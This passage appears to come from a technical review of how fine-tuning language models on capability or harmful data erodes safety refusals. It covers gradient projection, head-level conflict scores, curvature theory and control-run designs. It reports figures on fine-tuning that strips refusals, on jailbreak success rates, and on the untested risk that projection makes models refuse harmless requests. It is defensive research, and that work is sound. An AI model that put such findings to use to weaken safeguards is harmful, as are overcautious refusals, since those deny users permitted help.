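All three fine-tuning studies used gradient projection to remove the conflict they had measured. At each step, Zhang and colleagues compute the gradient on one refusal. They change the task gradient only when its inner product with this safety gradient is negative. They then remove the task gradient's components along the safety gradient's strongest output directions, usually about ten per weight matrix. The table gives the percentage of malicious instructions that each model complied with before fine-tuning and after five passes.

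| Model | Task data | Before (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Harmful answers | 1.5 | 95.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama | Mathematics | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama | SQL | 1.5 | 28.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral | Harmful answers | 23.6 | 98.5 | 24.0 |
| Mistral | Mathematics | 23.6 | 29.4 | 1.8 |
| Mistral | SQL | 23.6 | 34.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen | Harmful answers | 12.1 | 98.8 | 12.4 |
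| Qwen | Mathematics | 12.1 | 14.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen | SQL | 12.1 | 21.8 | 1.5 |

(For Qwen after ordinary training on SQL, the paper gives 21.8% in one place and 27.0% in two others.)

Projection barely reduced performance on the tasks. The largest drop was half a point, for Mistral on SQL, and Llama's mathematics accuracy was 84.7% with projection and 84.9% without it. On a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, projection increased training time from 1.26 to 1.61 GPU-hours. Removing 100 or 1,000 directions instead of ten noticeably reduced mathematics accuracy.

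Surprisingly, projection often left models much safer than they were before fine-tuning. Mistral went from 23.6% to 1.8% while learning mathematics, even though the method never adds the safety gradient to a step. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the steps with a positive inner product, which projection leaves unchanged. For example, suppose the inner product with the refusal's gradient is $+1$ in half of the steps and $-1$ in the other half. Over 100 ordinary steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the effects on the refusal's loss cancel out. If projection neutralises the 50 negative steps and keeps the 50 positive ones, that loss falls by 0.5 to first order.

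Projection can therefore improve safety even when the task doesn't conflict with safety on average, so its success on mathematics and SQL is not evidence that those tasks conflict with safety on average. The ratchet also fits the pattern in the table. Training on harmful answers pushes against refusals at almost every step, so there are few steps that help safety for projection to keep. On that data, projection only returned the models to roughly where they had started.

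A method that steadily pushes a model towards refusing might also make it refuse too much. Zhang and colleagues tested task accuracy and general knowledge, which would have revealed widespread refusals, but they did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous. The protection also weakened under deliberate attack. After fine-tuning on SQL with projection, the strongest automated attack on Mistral succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 100% after ordinary fine-tuning.

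They also prove that projection barely slows learning. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and ten removed directions, their bound on the number of steps grows by a factor of only 1.002. The proof assumes that the safety directions are random relative to the task gradient, although the paper argues that the two systematically oppose each other. A companion bound on the loss of safety assumes that the projected step is exactly perpendicular to the safety gradient. But ten directions miss 15% of the energy of Llama's safety gradient, and a projected step can still oppose the missed part, which has about 39% of the full gradient's length.

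Yi and colleagues remove only the component of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient, then add the safety gradient to the step. When 25% of the training data was harmful, their fine-tuned Gemma model gave unsafe answers to 4.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.5% after mixing safety examples into the data. Accuracy on film reviews stayed within half a point. Accuracy on mathematics, averaged over several proportions of harmful data, was 66.2% with the method and 60.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

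It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from projection. With 20% harmful data, the method gave 4.4% unsafe answers when it used the divergence from the original model and 11.7% when it used an ordinary refusal loss, so the choice of loss matters a good deal. Simple mixing gave 32.7%, but it used 100 safety examples and 1,000 task examples, whereas the projection method weights the two gradients equally. The comparison lacks a run with the same loss and weights but no projection.

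*NeuronGuard* does include a run without projection. On SST2, training on the plain sum of the two losses gave 59% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. With projection, accuracy was 92%, one point below a model fine-tuned without any defence. Projection also reduced the success rate of the attack that switches off safety neurons from 80% to 4%. These figures are averages over ten random seeds.

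However, another result from the same experiment doesn't fit the gradient-conflict explanation. *NeuronGuard* projects one of the two gradients, chosen at random, and leaves the other alone. Projecting both gave only 66% accuracy. For small steps of plain gradient descent, theory predicts that projecting both should work better, because then neither loss can rise, whereas if only the task gradient is projected, the safety gradient can still raise the task loss. The paper's explanation is that projecting both makes the steps too short, but mild conflicts cause little shortening, only 0.5% per gradient at a cosine of −0.1. Either the conflicts were much stronger than those in the other studies, or something besides conflict caused much of the difference in accuracy.

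The loss in task performance also varied more than the SST2 result suggests. On school mathematics, *NeuronGuard* reduced Llama's accuracy from 65% to 62% and Qwen's from 65% to 58%.

### The same answers under different prompts

Giordani's two datasets contain identical insecure code, so differences between their gradients can't come from the length or style of the answers. Earlier work had found that a model becomes broadly misaligned when trained on the version with ordinary programming requests, but not when trained on the educational version, in which the user gives a legitimate reason for wanting vulnerable code.

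Giordani computed 400 single-example gradients from each dataset before fine-tuning the model on either. Each gradient covered one weight matrix in the last attention layer. That matrix has about 26 million entries, less than 0.1% of the model's parameters. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, unlike those from different datasets.

Subtracting a mean could by itself have made the two datasets' gradients look opposed. The gradients still form two groups, so the prompt alone changes what the model would learn from the same answer. But superficial differences between the prompts could explain this grouping. In the sample prompts that the paper prints, the educational versions are more than twice as long and end with the same note about legitimate purposes, and shared text tends to make gradients similar. Giordani acknowledges that structural differences between the datasets could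 have produced the effect.

The comparison contains no separate capability objective, so it can't show whether safety and capability conflict. It does suggest that a cosine measured on task data alone might change if the same task came with a different system prompt or explanation.

### Pretraining data

Li and colleagues looked for gradient conflict at a much larger scale, between the sources of text in pretraining mixtures. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on six kinds of English text, including books, news and forum posts. The cosines between the sources' gradients started high and declined. Gradients from related languages, such as English and German, stayed closer than those from unrelated ones. Rising gradient noise could explain part of the decline.

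The gradients conflicted so little that projection had almost nothing to remove. On a 270-million-parameter model trained on English and Hindi, the projection method of Yu and colleagues performed about as well as plain mixing on a test of commonsense sentence completion.

The sources still competed. Li and colleagues also propose a method that adjusts each source's share of the batch during training, favouring sources with large gradients and little noise. In training on English, Hindi and German, the method lowered the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) on English from 11.1 to 9.5, but raised it on German from 9.3 to 13.9 and on Hindi from 4.5 to 5.3. A model can therefore get worse on one source without any gradient conflict, apparently because other sources take up more of each batch. Performance on safety data could worsen in the same way if a developer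 added a large amount of capability data and kept the batch size fixed.

Training on all of these sources has the same objective, predicting the next token of ordinary text, and none of it rewards refusing a request. The lack of conflict between German and English is therefore weak evidence about whether training on refusals conflicts with training on mathematics.

### Larger models and other kinds of training

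The largest model in the five studies has 32 billion parameters, and the measurement on it covered a single matrix. Researchers compared a safety gradient with a task gradient only in models with at most 8 billion parameters. Kimi K2, whose pretraining run was spike-free, has a trillion. In all three safety studies, researchers fine-tuned a finished model on labelled examples, so the studies contain no measurements from the original safety training or from reinforcement learning.

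In models of up to about 8 billion parameters, the kind of data and the stage of training seem to affect gradient conflict more than model size does. Li and colleagues argue that conflict is common in small language models and rare in large ones, but their largest model has 1 billion parameters, and other researchers reported conflict in fine-tuned models four to eight times that size. Conflict might become rarer in even larger models, which have more room to keep objectives apart, but these studies did not measure any.

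## Whether gradient conflict predicts lost safety or capability

Gradient conflict is a useful warning only if more conflict predicts more damage later. Researchers looked for this link in machine translation before they looked for it in safety training. In *Gradient Vaccine*, Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020) found that related languages had more similar gradients in multilingual translation models, and that higher similarity was correlated with better translation. Related languages may also help each other for other reasons, so this correlation does not show that conflict makes translation worse.

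### Conflict by attention head

The strongest evidence for prediction in safety training comes from *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, which tests whether a score computed before training shows how much capability the training will cost. The method, called CAST, gives each attention head a score that is the product of two numbers. One is the conflict score described earlier, $(1-\cos)/2$, computed from 500 harmful prompts and 500 questions from MMLU, the broad knowledge test. The other is the head's sensitivity. The program switches the head off, records how much MMLU accuracy and the refusal rate change, and converts both changes to percentile ranks $u$ and $s$ between 0 and 1. The sensitivity is then

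$$e^{\,u-s}.$$

A head at the 90th percentile for accuracy and the 20th for refusals has a sensitivity of about 2.0. If its safety and capability gradients are perpendicular, its conflict is 0.5 and its score is 1.0. If the two percentiles were swapped, the score would be 0.25.

The researchers sorted the heads of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters into four equal groups by score. They then ran the same safety training four times on each model, updating a different group each time. When only the highest-scoring group was trained, Llama lost 10.1 points on general tests and gained 24.6 on safety tests, or 0.41 points lost per point gained. When only the lowest-scoring group was trained, it lost 4.8 and gained 25.4, or 0.19 points lost per point gained.

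The researchers repeated this with heads sorted by conflict alone and by sensitivity alone. The table shows the correlation between a group's average score and the resulting drop in performance, first on all four general tests and then on MMLU only.

| Model | Cost measured on | Conflict alone | Sensitivity alone | Product of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | All general tests | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
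| Llama | MMLU | −0.13 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Qwen | All general tests | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Qwen | MMLU | 0.52 | −0.10 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | All general tests | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Mistral | MMLU | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The product predicts well in all three models, while conflict alone ranges from useless to excellent. But each correlation rests on only four points. For four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so a value at least as far from zero as 0.73 occurs 27% of the time. The agreement between models is more convincing. If the numbers were unrelated and the three models were independent, all three correlations would reach 0.73 or more about 0.25% of the time.

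Qwen's 0.73 depends almost entirely on the lowest-scoring group, which ended with a general average of 73.3. The other three groups ended between 53 and 55, in no particular order. A random quarter of the heads ended at 70.5, far above those three. Most of the difference came from school mathematics, where accuracy either stayed above 70% or fell to between 30% and 36%. Some of the models trained on all heads had stopped writing out their reasoning, a change that could make accuracy collapse suddenly instead of falling in proportion to the conflict.

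The researchers also combined CAST with the gradient projection of Yu and colleagues, which roughly tests whether opposed gradients caused the damage in the high-scoring heads. If they did, projection should have prevented much of it. Projection raised that group's general average from 56.0 to 62.0 on Llama and from 19.3 to 34.9 on Mistral, but only from 54.8 to 55.7 on Qwen. It used MMLU gradients, and Qwen's losses were mostly in mathematics, so it may have protected the wrong capability.

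The choice of capability data also affected the ranking of the heads. When the researchers computed the scores from 100 school mathematics problems instead of MMLU questions, the lowest-scoring group was no longer the best to train. On Llama, training that group gave a general average of 54.7, compared with 62.1 for the group with the next-lowest scores. Their explanation is that switching off one head rarely breaks a long chain of reasoning, because other heads compensate, so the score underrates heads that matter for mathematics.

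CAST predicts which heads safety training can't change without a large loss of capability. The experiment did not test whether conflict predicts how much safety a model loses in capability training, or whether it predicts that one whole training run will do more damage than another. Computing the scores is also slow. At the reported rate of about one minute per head, scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 17 hours on one processor.

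### Accuracy that fell without negative cosines

Lu and Jiang provide the strongest evidence against gradient conflict as a predictor. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on several rewards at once and compared nine published ways of weighting the objectives, five that combine rewards and four that combine gradients. Most of the experiments used mathematics problems, with separate rewards for a correct answer, a clear layout, and an answer shorter than the average so far.

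Lu and Jiang say that an objective suffers interference if it falls from its peak by more than both its usual fluctuation between evaluations and 15% of its range, and at least one other objective improves after that peak. If accuracy rises from 0.02 to 0.50, for example, its range is 0.48, so it has to fall by more than 0.072 to pass the 15% threshold. They chose the 15% threshold because it separated their accuracy-only runs from their multi-reward runs, so the definition partly depends on the results it describes.

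By this definition, 19 of 30 runs on three small models showed interference, and in all 19 the objective that fell was accuracy. Eighteen of these runs were on two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the objectives were weighted equally, accuracy on the base version fell from 0.50 to 0.36 while answers shrank to about 113 tokens. A run rewarded for accuracy alone ended at 0.54, so most of the decline came from combining the objectives. Results also varied among larger models, with accuracy falling from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B but rising from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B.

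The cosines between the rewards' gradients stayed mostly non-negative throughout training and drifted towards zero, so a developer watching for negative values would have had little warning. MGDA, which looks for a combined step that hurts none of the objectives, lost the most accuracy, falling 0.42 from its peak.

Wei and colleagues found that reward gradients can be very noisy, so a drift in these cosines towards zero may reflect growing noise. If the program computes all three gradients from the same sampled answers, their shared noise also makes the cosines more positive, which could hide a conflict. Using separate samples for each reward would show whether it did.

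Reward covariance, which can be computed without gradients, also did not reveal the decline in accuracy. An objective should improve when answers with a high combined score also tend to earn more of that objective's reward. In the mathematics runs, fewer than 1% of training prompts had a negative covariance for accuracy. On a summarisation task, the reward for covering the reference summary fell from 0.24 to 0.05 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, yet only about 2% of prompts had a negative covariance. The measure did better on a test of following explicit instructions, where 42% of prompts had a negative covariance for helpfulness, which declined slightly.

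Lu and Jiang attribute the misses to the law being local, meaning that it describes only a single step. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a long decline is made up of single steps, and accuracy must have fallen in some of them. One possible cause is that the law treats each prompt separately, so it would not capture a tendency toward shorter answers spreading from easy problems to ones that need longer working. Another is that the covariance came from training prompts and the accuracy from test prompts.

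Lu and Jiang built a controller that raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. With a target of 0.40, it reduced the fall in accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101. But the covariance was normally between 0.05 and 0.16, so the controller raised the accuracy weight at every step, until it reached 74% of the total. At targets within the normal range, the controller barely helped. Its success at 0.40 therefore shows that accuracy benefits from a larger weight, but is little evidence of how well covariance predicts a decline.

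Their safety experiment could not have shown interference because it scored harmlessness with a classifier that detects toxic language, and the average score was already 0.999 before training. Polite instructions for something dangerous would also score well. The case against gradient conflict in these experiments therefore comes from mathematics, summarization and similar tasks, not from refusals.

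### Conflict counts in image models

In earlier research on image models, performance changed a great deal while the frequency of gradient conflict stayed about the same, so conflict counts could not have predicted the changes. Royer and colleagues trained networks jointly on pairs of tasks or datasets and compared each one with a network of the same size trained on a single dataset. Joint training generally worked better in larger networks, and for photographs paired with sketches, it went from harmful to helpful as the network grew. Loss weights also affected performance, especially when the datasets were unbalanced. Neither network size nor loss weights had much effect on how often gradients conflicted.

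However, counting negative cosines is a crude way to measure conflict, because a cosine of −0.01 counts as much as one of −0.9 and the count depends partly on batch noise. A measure that accounted for gradient length and noise might have correlated more closely with performance.

*Recon* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) began with a pilot study of methods that alter conflicting gradients, recording the gradient cosines at every training step on four image benchmarks. Compared with ordinary joint training, four such methods reduced the number of conflicts only slightly, and in some cases increased it. This can happen because projection changes the step that the model takes, but the gradients of the two losses can still conflict at the next point.

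Shi and colleagues then used conflict to decide which layers the tasks should share. They trained a network for a while, counted how often the cosine in each layer fell below a chosen threshold, and gave each task its own copy of the layers where this happened most. They then trained the modified network from scratch. On a benchmark with two tasks, the original network performed 0.94% worse than separate networks for each task. The modified network performed 0.33% worse than the separate networks and was only 1.4% larger than the original. On a set of face-recognition tasks, the average error fell from 8.33% to 8.22%, but the network grew by 57%, and the extra parameters may explain some of the gain.

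CAST and *Recon* both use gradient conflict to compare parts of one network, with useful results. Royer and colleagues compared whole training runs, and the conflict count was uninformative. Comparing parts of a network is probably easier because the learning rate, data and batch size are the same for every part.

### How curvature can defeat an early measurement

Springer and colleagues explain theoretically why a measurement at the start of training can miss later damage. A capability gradient can start perpendicular to every direction that matters for safety and then turn towards those directions as training changes the model's weights, because the capability loss is curved.

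Their argument requires three conditions at the starting parameters. Safety must depend sharply on only a few directions, which they define as the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix $F$. The capability gradient $g_c$ must have almost no component in those directions. And the curvature of the capability loss must bend the path into them. If $P$ keeps only the part of a vector in the sensitive directions, and $H_c$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the capability loss, the last condition is

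$$\|F^{1/2}P\,H_c\,g_c\|\ge\gamma$$

for some positive number $\gamma$. The product $H_c g_c$ describes how the capability gradient changes as the parameters move along it.

To see where this leads, let $t$ be the learning rate times the number of steps. For very small steps, the change in the parameters is approximately

$$-t\,g_c+\frac{t^2}{2}H_c\,g_c .$$

The first term has almost no effect on safety because $g_c$ is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions. The second term has a component in those directions that grows with $t^2$. Near its minimum, the safety loss grows with the square of the distance moved in those directions, and therefore with $t^4$.

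Capability training can do little damage to safety at first and much more later, as a model with two parameters shows. Let the capability loss be $-x-0.1xy$ and the safety loss $5y^2$, and start from $x=y=0$. The capability gradient is $(-1,0)$, so training on the capability loss at first changes only $x$, which has no effect on safety. But as $x$ grows, increasing $y$ also lowers the capability loss, so training increases $y$ too. At $t=1$, $y$ is about 0.05 and the safety loss 0.0125. At $t=2$, $y$ is about 0.20 and the safety loss 0.20, sixteen times higher. A developer who saw the small increase in safety loss in the first half of the run would not expect the much larger increase in the second.

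The cosine is undefined at the start of this example because the safety gradient is zero, but it is about −0.10 at $t=1$ and −0.19 at $t=2$. So the curvature argument is a case against measuring only once, because a second measurement would have found the conflict.

### Assumptions behind the fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues show that a weaker local condition can replace the assumption that the original model is exactly optimal on the safety data. But they assume that training follows the exact capability gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real fine-tuning uses noisy batches and usually Adam.

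The proof also has a gap, because its lower bound on the safety loss subtracts an error term that may grow with $t^3$. For small $t$, a cubic term is larger than a fourth-power term, so the bound does not guarantee that the loss increases. For example, a bound of $0.0125t^4-0.1t^3$ would be negative until $t=8$, where the small-$t$ approximation may no longer hold. The two-parameter example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. The law is therefore a plausible mechanism that still needs a stronger proof or a direct test.

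The paper also argues that existing projection methods fail because they rely on sensitive directions measured at a single point in training. This does not follow from the basic form of the theorem, which describes training without any projection. In the example, removing the $y$ component from every step would keep the safety loss at zero. A fixed projection would fail if the sensitive directions rotated during training. Zhang and colleagues' projection is less prone to this problem because it recomputes the safety gradient at every step.

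### Experiments with the overlap score

Springer and colleagues tested parts of this theory on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Most of the curvature for safe responses lay in a few directions, as the first condition requires. They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and compared the harmfulness of each resulting model with their Overlap Score, which weights the finished update by its effect on safe responses. To measure harmfulness, they had another model rate the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

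| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random general instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Selected general instructions | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
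| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the financial and medical advice had overlap scores similar to those of the harmful answers, and the first three datasets scored much lower. The exception was the selected general instructions, 100 examples that earlier researchers had chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Training on them made both models much more harmful, but their overlap scores did not stand out from those of the harmless datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that random projection added too much noise, or that the examples were too varied.

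The separation is also weaker for Qwen than for Llama. School mathematics is classed as a harmless dataset with low overlap, yet it raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, close to the 3.78 from risky financial advice. An accurate predictor should have given these two datasets similar scores.

Springer and colleagues suggest that the score worked less well with low-rank adapters because adapters create new dominant directions in the weight matrices, and the original model's Fisher matrix describes these directions poorly. They also think the score may need to include the curvature of the capability loss. Either problem would limit the score's usefulness, because many developers fine-tune with adapters.

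Even the good results with full fine-tuning support only part of the theory. The experiments did not measure whether the capability gradient started perpendicular to the sensitive directions, how strongly curvature bent the path, or whether the safety loss grew with the fourth power of time. Some datasets may also score high because they change the model more, since the score is not divided by the squared length of the update.

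Springer and colleagues say the missing curvature calculation would take too much computation. The full matrix $H_c$ is far too large to compute, but the condition needs only the product $H_c g_c$, which a program can estimate from two gradients, one at the current parameters and one a short distance away along $g_c$. In the two-parameter example, moving by $0.01g_c$ changes the gradient from $(-1,0)$ to $(-1,0.001)$. Dividing the difference by 0.01 gives $(0,0.1)$, the exact product. For a language model, both gradients would have to come from the same large batch, or noise would hide the difference.

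### Low-conflict data that still breaks safety

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer can protect a model by choosing fine-tuning examples with little conflict. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and two versions of it with extra safety training, on 100 harmless examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. They chose the examples either at random or as the least conflicting under one of two published ranking methods. The first method compares each example's gradient with a gradient from harmful answers, and the second identifies outliers in harmless data. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning.

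| Starting model | Random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| Plus 256 refusals | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| Plus 10,000 refusals | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that examples with outlying, conflicting gradients are sufficient to cause the collapse but not necessary. Their results support the claim that such examples aren't necessary, since more than half of the harmful requests succeeded even with the least conflicting examples. They give no figures for the most conflicting examples, so the claim that these are sufficient rests on earlier studies. Low-conflict examples did less damage in five of the six comparisons, by as much as 29 points, so ranking examples by conflict helped predict severity. Guo and colleagues understate these differences when they describe the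 damage from different subsets at one point as comparable.

The least conflicting examples in a dataset may still conflict with safety. The first ranking also measures similarity to harmful answers rather than opposition to refusals. These are related, but an example could look nothing like a harmful answer and still make refusals less likely.

The training steps were also large enough that their size, as well as their direction, could have caused damage. About 25 steps of full fine-tuning on 100 random examples reduced the standard model's MMLU accuracy from 68.6% to 55.0%. With low-rank adapters and the same number of examples, accuracy was 68.2% and only 2.4% of harmful requests succeeded. The cosine predicts the effect of small steps, so a run that also cuts MMLU accuracy by about a fifth is a hard test for it.

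### The safety-routing explanation

Guo and colleagues explain the collapse differently. They propose that a fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They call the step from recognition to refusal "routing".

The best evidence for their account is how easily safety returns. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, just 10 safety examples reduced the success rate of harmful requests to zero. Starting each answer with a fixed apology, without any training, reduced the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% for the model with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the one with 10,000. If fine-tuning had erased the model's knowledge of which requests are harmful, a fixed phrase could not have restored it.

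They also measured how sharply the probability of refusals depends on each part of the network. After fine-tuning, this sharpness rose 11.2-fold in one weight matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold in a similar experiment with science questions. However, they estimated sharpness from squared gradients on written refusals, and those gradients grow when refusals become less likely. If the probability of the first refusing word falls from 0.9 to 0.3, its error signal grows from 0.1 to 0.7, and the square grows 49-fold. The increase may therefore be a result of lost safety rather than its cause. This effect doesn't explain why sharpness fell in the middle layers, so the location of the change is still informative.

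In another test, Guo and colleagues copied the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, just before the first word of the answer. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing, which they take as evidence that the last layer controls the change. But the model computes its first word directly from that state, so copying it would restore the preference no matter where in the network the damage occurred. The effects at earlier layers, which grew gradually with depth, are more informative.

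If routing is the weak point, a whole-model cosine could easily fail to show a conflict confined to the last layers. Measuring the cosine layer by layer on the first few tokens of refusals would test this account better.

### Measuring along the run

The curvature argument has a simple answer in principle. For very small steps of plain gradient descent, the safety loss changes at the rate $-g_s\cdot g_c$, so adding up this quantity along the run gives the total change:

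$$L_s(T)-L_s(0)=-\int_0^T g_s\cdot g_c\,dt .$$

The inner products along the training path account for the entire change in safety loss, even if the path bends. In the two-parameter example, the safety loss rises by 0.20 between $t=0$ and $t=2$. A single measurement at the start predicts no rise. Three evenly spaced measurements, joined by straight lines, predict 0.25, and five predict 0.21. The calculation needs inner products rather than cosines, because the cosine ignores gradient length.

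The same reasoning applies to measures that use estimated directions. CAST acknowledges that its map of conflicting heads is fixed before training and could go out of date. Recomputing the map at a few checkpoints would show how quickly that happens. Springer and colleagues recommend monitoring movement in the sensitive directions during training, and say a projection has to follow those directions as they change.

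Correcting for batch noise would make the readings more reliable, especially near-zero cosines like those of Lu and Jiang. But the corrected readings would miss one source of damage. Suppose the safety loss is at its minimum and has curvature 10 along one parameter, and each capability step moves that parameter by 0.02 in a random direction. The average inner product is zero, so perfectly corrected readings would show no conflict. After 25 steps, though, the safety loss has risen by an average of $25\cdot\tfrac12\cdot10\cdot0.02^2=0.05$. If all 25 steps had gone the same way, it would have risen by 1.25. Such drift could partly explain why low-conflict examples still do damage, and predicting it requires the curvature of the safety loss as well as the inner product.

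A direct test would compare the predicted rise in the safety loss with the actual rise on held-out refusals at regular intervals during several fine-tuning runs. The low-conflict and random subsets of Guo and colleagues would suit this test because they come from the same dataset and are the same size, yet the damage they did differed by up to 29 points.

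## Testing interference with control runs

Measuring interference directly requires comparing training on both objectives with training that leaves one out. This comparison can be as small as a single training step or as large as dozens of full runs.

### One-step lookahead

The control that needs the least compute is a single training step. The researcher loads a saved checkpoint and the optimizer's running averages, measures the safety loss on a fixed set of held-out refusals, takes one step on a capability batch, and measures the loss on the same refusals again. The researcher then restores the checkpoint and repeats the test with other capability batches.

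Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, used this test to decide which image tasks a network should learn together. For the effect of a capability step on safety, their score is

$$Z_{c\to s}=1-\frac{L_s(\theta')}{L_s(\theta)},$$

where $\theta'$ stands for the parameters after the step. A negative score means that the step raised the safety loss. In the earlier example with a cosine of $-0.28$, a capability step at a learning rate of 0.01 raised the safety loss by 0.076. If the loss started at 0.5, the score is $-0.15$.

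Unlike the cosine, the score reflects curvature and, if the program takes the step with Adam, Adam's rescaling. Dividing by the starting loss removes the units but exaggerates small changes when that loss is near zero. A rise from 0.010 to 0.015 gives a score of $-0.5$, though the model would refuse almost as often as before. The raw change is therefore worth recording too.

Each measurement takes one capability gradient and two evaluations of the safety loss. Fifty and colleagues found that measuring every 10 steps led to groupings as good as measuring at every step and made the run 3.2 times faster. Both beat random groupings by 5.1%. Measuring every 100 steps reduced this advantage to 2.1%, and measuring only in the first quarter of training reduced it to 3.7%, so the measurements should be frequent and cover the whole run.

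The score was a useful but uneven guide to the results of full training. The researchers used it to choose a training partner for each of nine facial attributes. It chose the best partner for two attributes, one no worse than a random choice for six, and the worst possible partner for the ninth. The gains from the chosen partners had a correlation of 0.93 with the gains from the best ones, but this falls to about 0.63 without one attribute that had a very large gain. Lookahead also chose better groups than gradient cosine similarity did on the face data, but the two methods did equally well on five tasks with indoor scenes.

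Lookahead tests only one step at a time, like the threshold search of Kalra and colleagues, so it can miss damage that builds up over a run. Fifty and colleagues show that even with simple quadratic losses, the partner with the better score can give the worse final result. Small changes can also be lost to rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. Taking 20 or 50 capability steps before the second measurement reduces both problems and turns the lookahead into a short control run.

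### Estimating many control runs at once

Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024), in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, estimate the results of many joint runs without training each one. They first train a base model on all the tasks together. They then assume that the model's output $f$ on an example $x$ changes in a straight line as the parameters move from the base values $\theta$ to new values $W$:

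$$f_W(x)\approx f_\theta(x)+\nabla f_\theta(x)\cdot(W-\theta).$$

Under this assumption, training on any subset of the tasks becomes a logistic regression on the examples' gradients. Random projection shortens each gradient to 200 numbers, so the regression is quick to solve. When the parameter vectors of two small language models moved by 10% of their length, the squared error of the approximation was about 0.5% of the squared output.

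On 100 labelling tasks from a social network, the estimates for groups of tasks differed from the results of real training by a relative squared distance of 2.7%, or a typical error of about 16%, while using about 3% of the computation. The distance is measured relative to the full size of the scores, including their average, so guessing the average can also give a small distance. If the true scores averaged 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, guessing 0.8 every time would give a squared distance of 1.5%.

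This method saves no training when there is only one safety objective and one capability objective, because there are only three combinations to train and Li, Sharma and Zhang use five base models in their preferred setting. It could help a developer with ten kinds of safety data and ten kinds of capability data, which make 190 pairs. The estimates could show which pairs are worth testing with a real control run.

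### Branching from one checkpoint

The most direct test trains three copies of the same checkpoint, one on capability only, one on safety only and one on both. If $C$ is a capability score and $S$ a safety score, the interference with each objective is

$$I_C=C_{\text{capability only}}-C_{\text{both}},\qquad I_S=S_{\text{safety only}}-S_{\text{both}}.$$

Lu and Jiang's accuracy-only run was a control of this kind, but with only one branch. The starting checkpoint can't replace the single-objective branches, because it doesn't show how much the model would have gained without the other objective.

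The combined branch must train on as much of each objective's data as the separate branches do. Suppose a model reaches 70% accuracy after training on 10,000 mathematics problems and 66% after training on 5,000. If a developer replaces half of the 10,000 problems with refusal examples and the model reaches 65%, the apparent interference is 5 points, but 4 of those come from training on fewer mathematics problems, not from the refusal examples.

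Adding safety data to the capability batch avoids this mistake. If the capability branch uses 32 mathematics problems per batch, the combined branch should use the same 32 problems in the same order, plus 32 refusal examples. The program should average the loss within each objective before adding the two averages, so that the refusal examples don't reduce the weight of the mathematics loss.

A baseline in the OGPSA experiments, discussed below, shows that keeping all the safety examples is not enough to isolate interference. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, then repeated the training with 10,000 general examples added. The score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) fell from 90.5 to 70.4, and refusals of toxic prompts from real users fell from 64.2% to 26.6%. The number of input tokens also rose from 4.0 million to 25.2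 million, so the safety examples supplied only about 16% of them. If the program averaged the loss over tokens, each safety example counted for far less than before, and the comparison can't show how much of the decline came from interference and how much from this reduced weight.

Adding refusals also makes the batches larger and changes Adam's rescaling. A fourth branch can control for both effects by replacing the refusals with harmless questions whose answers are the same length, as with the gradient baselines.

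Each branch needs its own learning rate, because a rate that suits one loss can be too high for the sum of two. The developer can try several rates per branch, choose the one with the lowest held-out loss, and run new seeds at that rate. For the combined branch, the held-out loss should use the same loss weights as training. When Fifty and colleagues doubled the learning rate, the best task groupings changed. Using the groupings chosen at the doubled rate with the normal rate gave accuracy 1.2% to 3.2% below the best possible. A finding of interference therefore applies to the learning rate, batch size and model used in the test.

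The test takes 12 tuning runs (four learning rates for each of three branches) and 15 final runs (five seeds for each branch). Stopping every branch after a tenth of the planned training would cut compute by 90%, but short branches can miss damage that speeds up later, as in the curvature example of Springer and colleagues.

### An invented example

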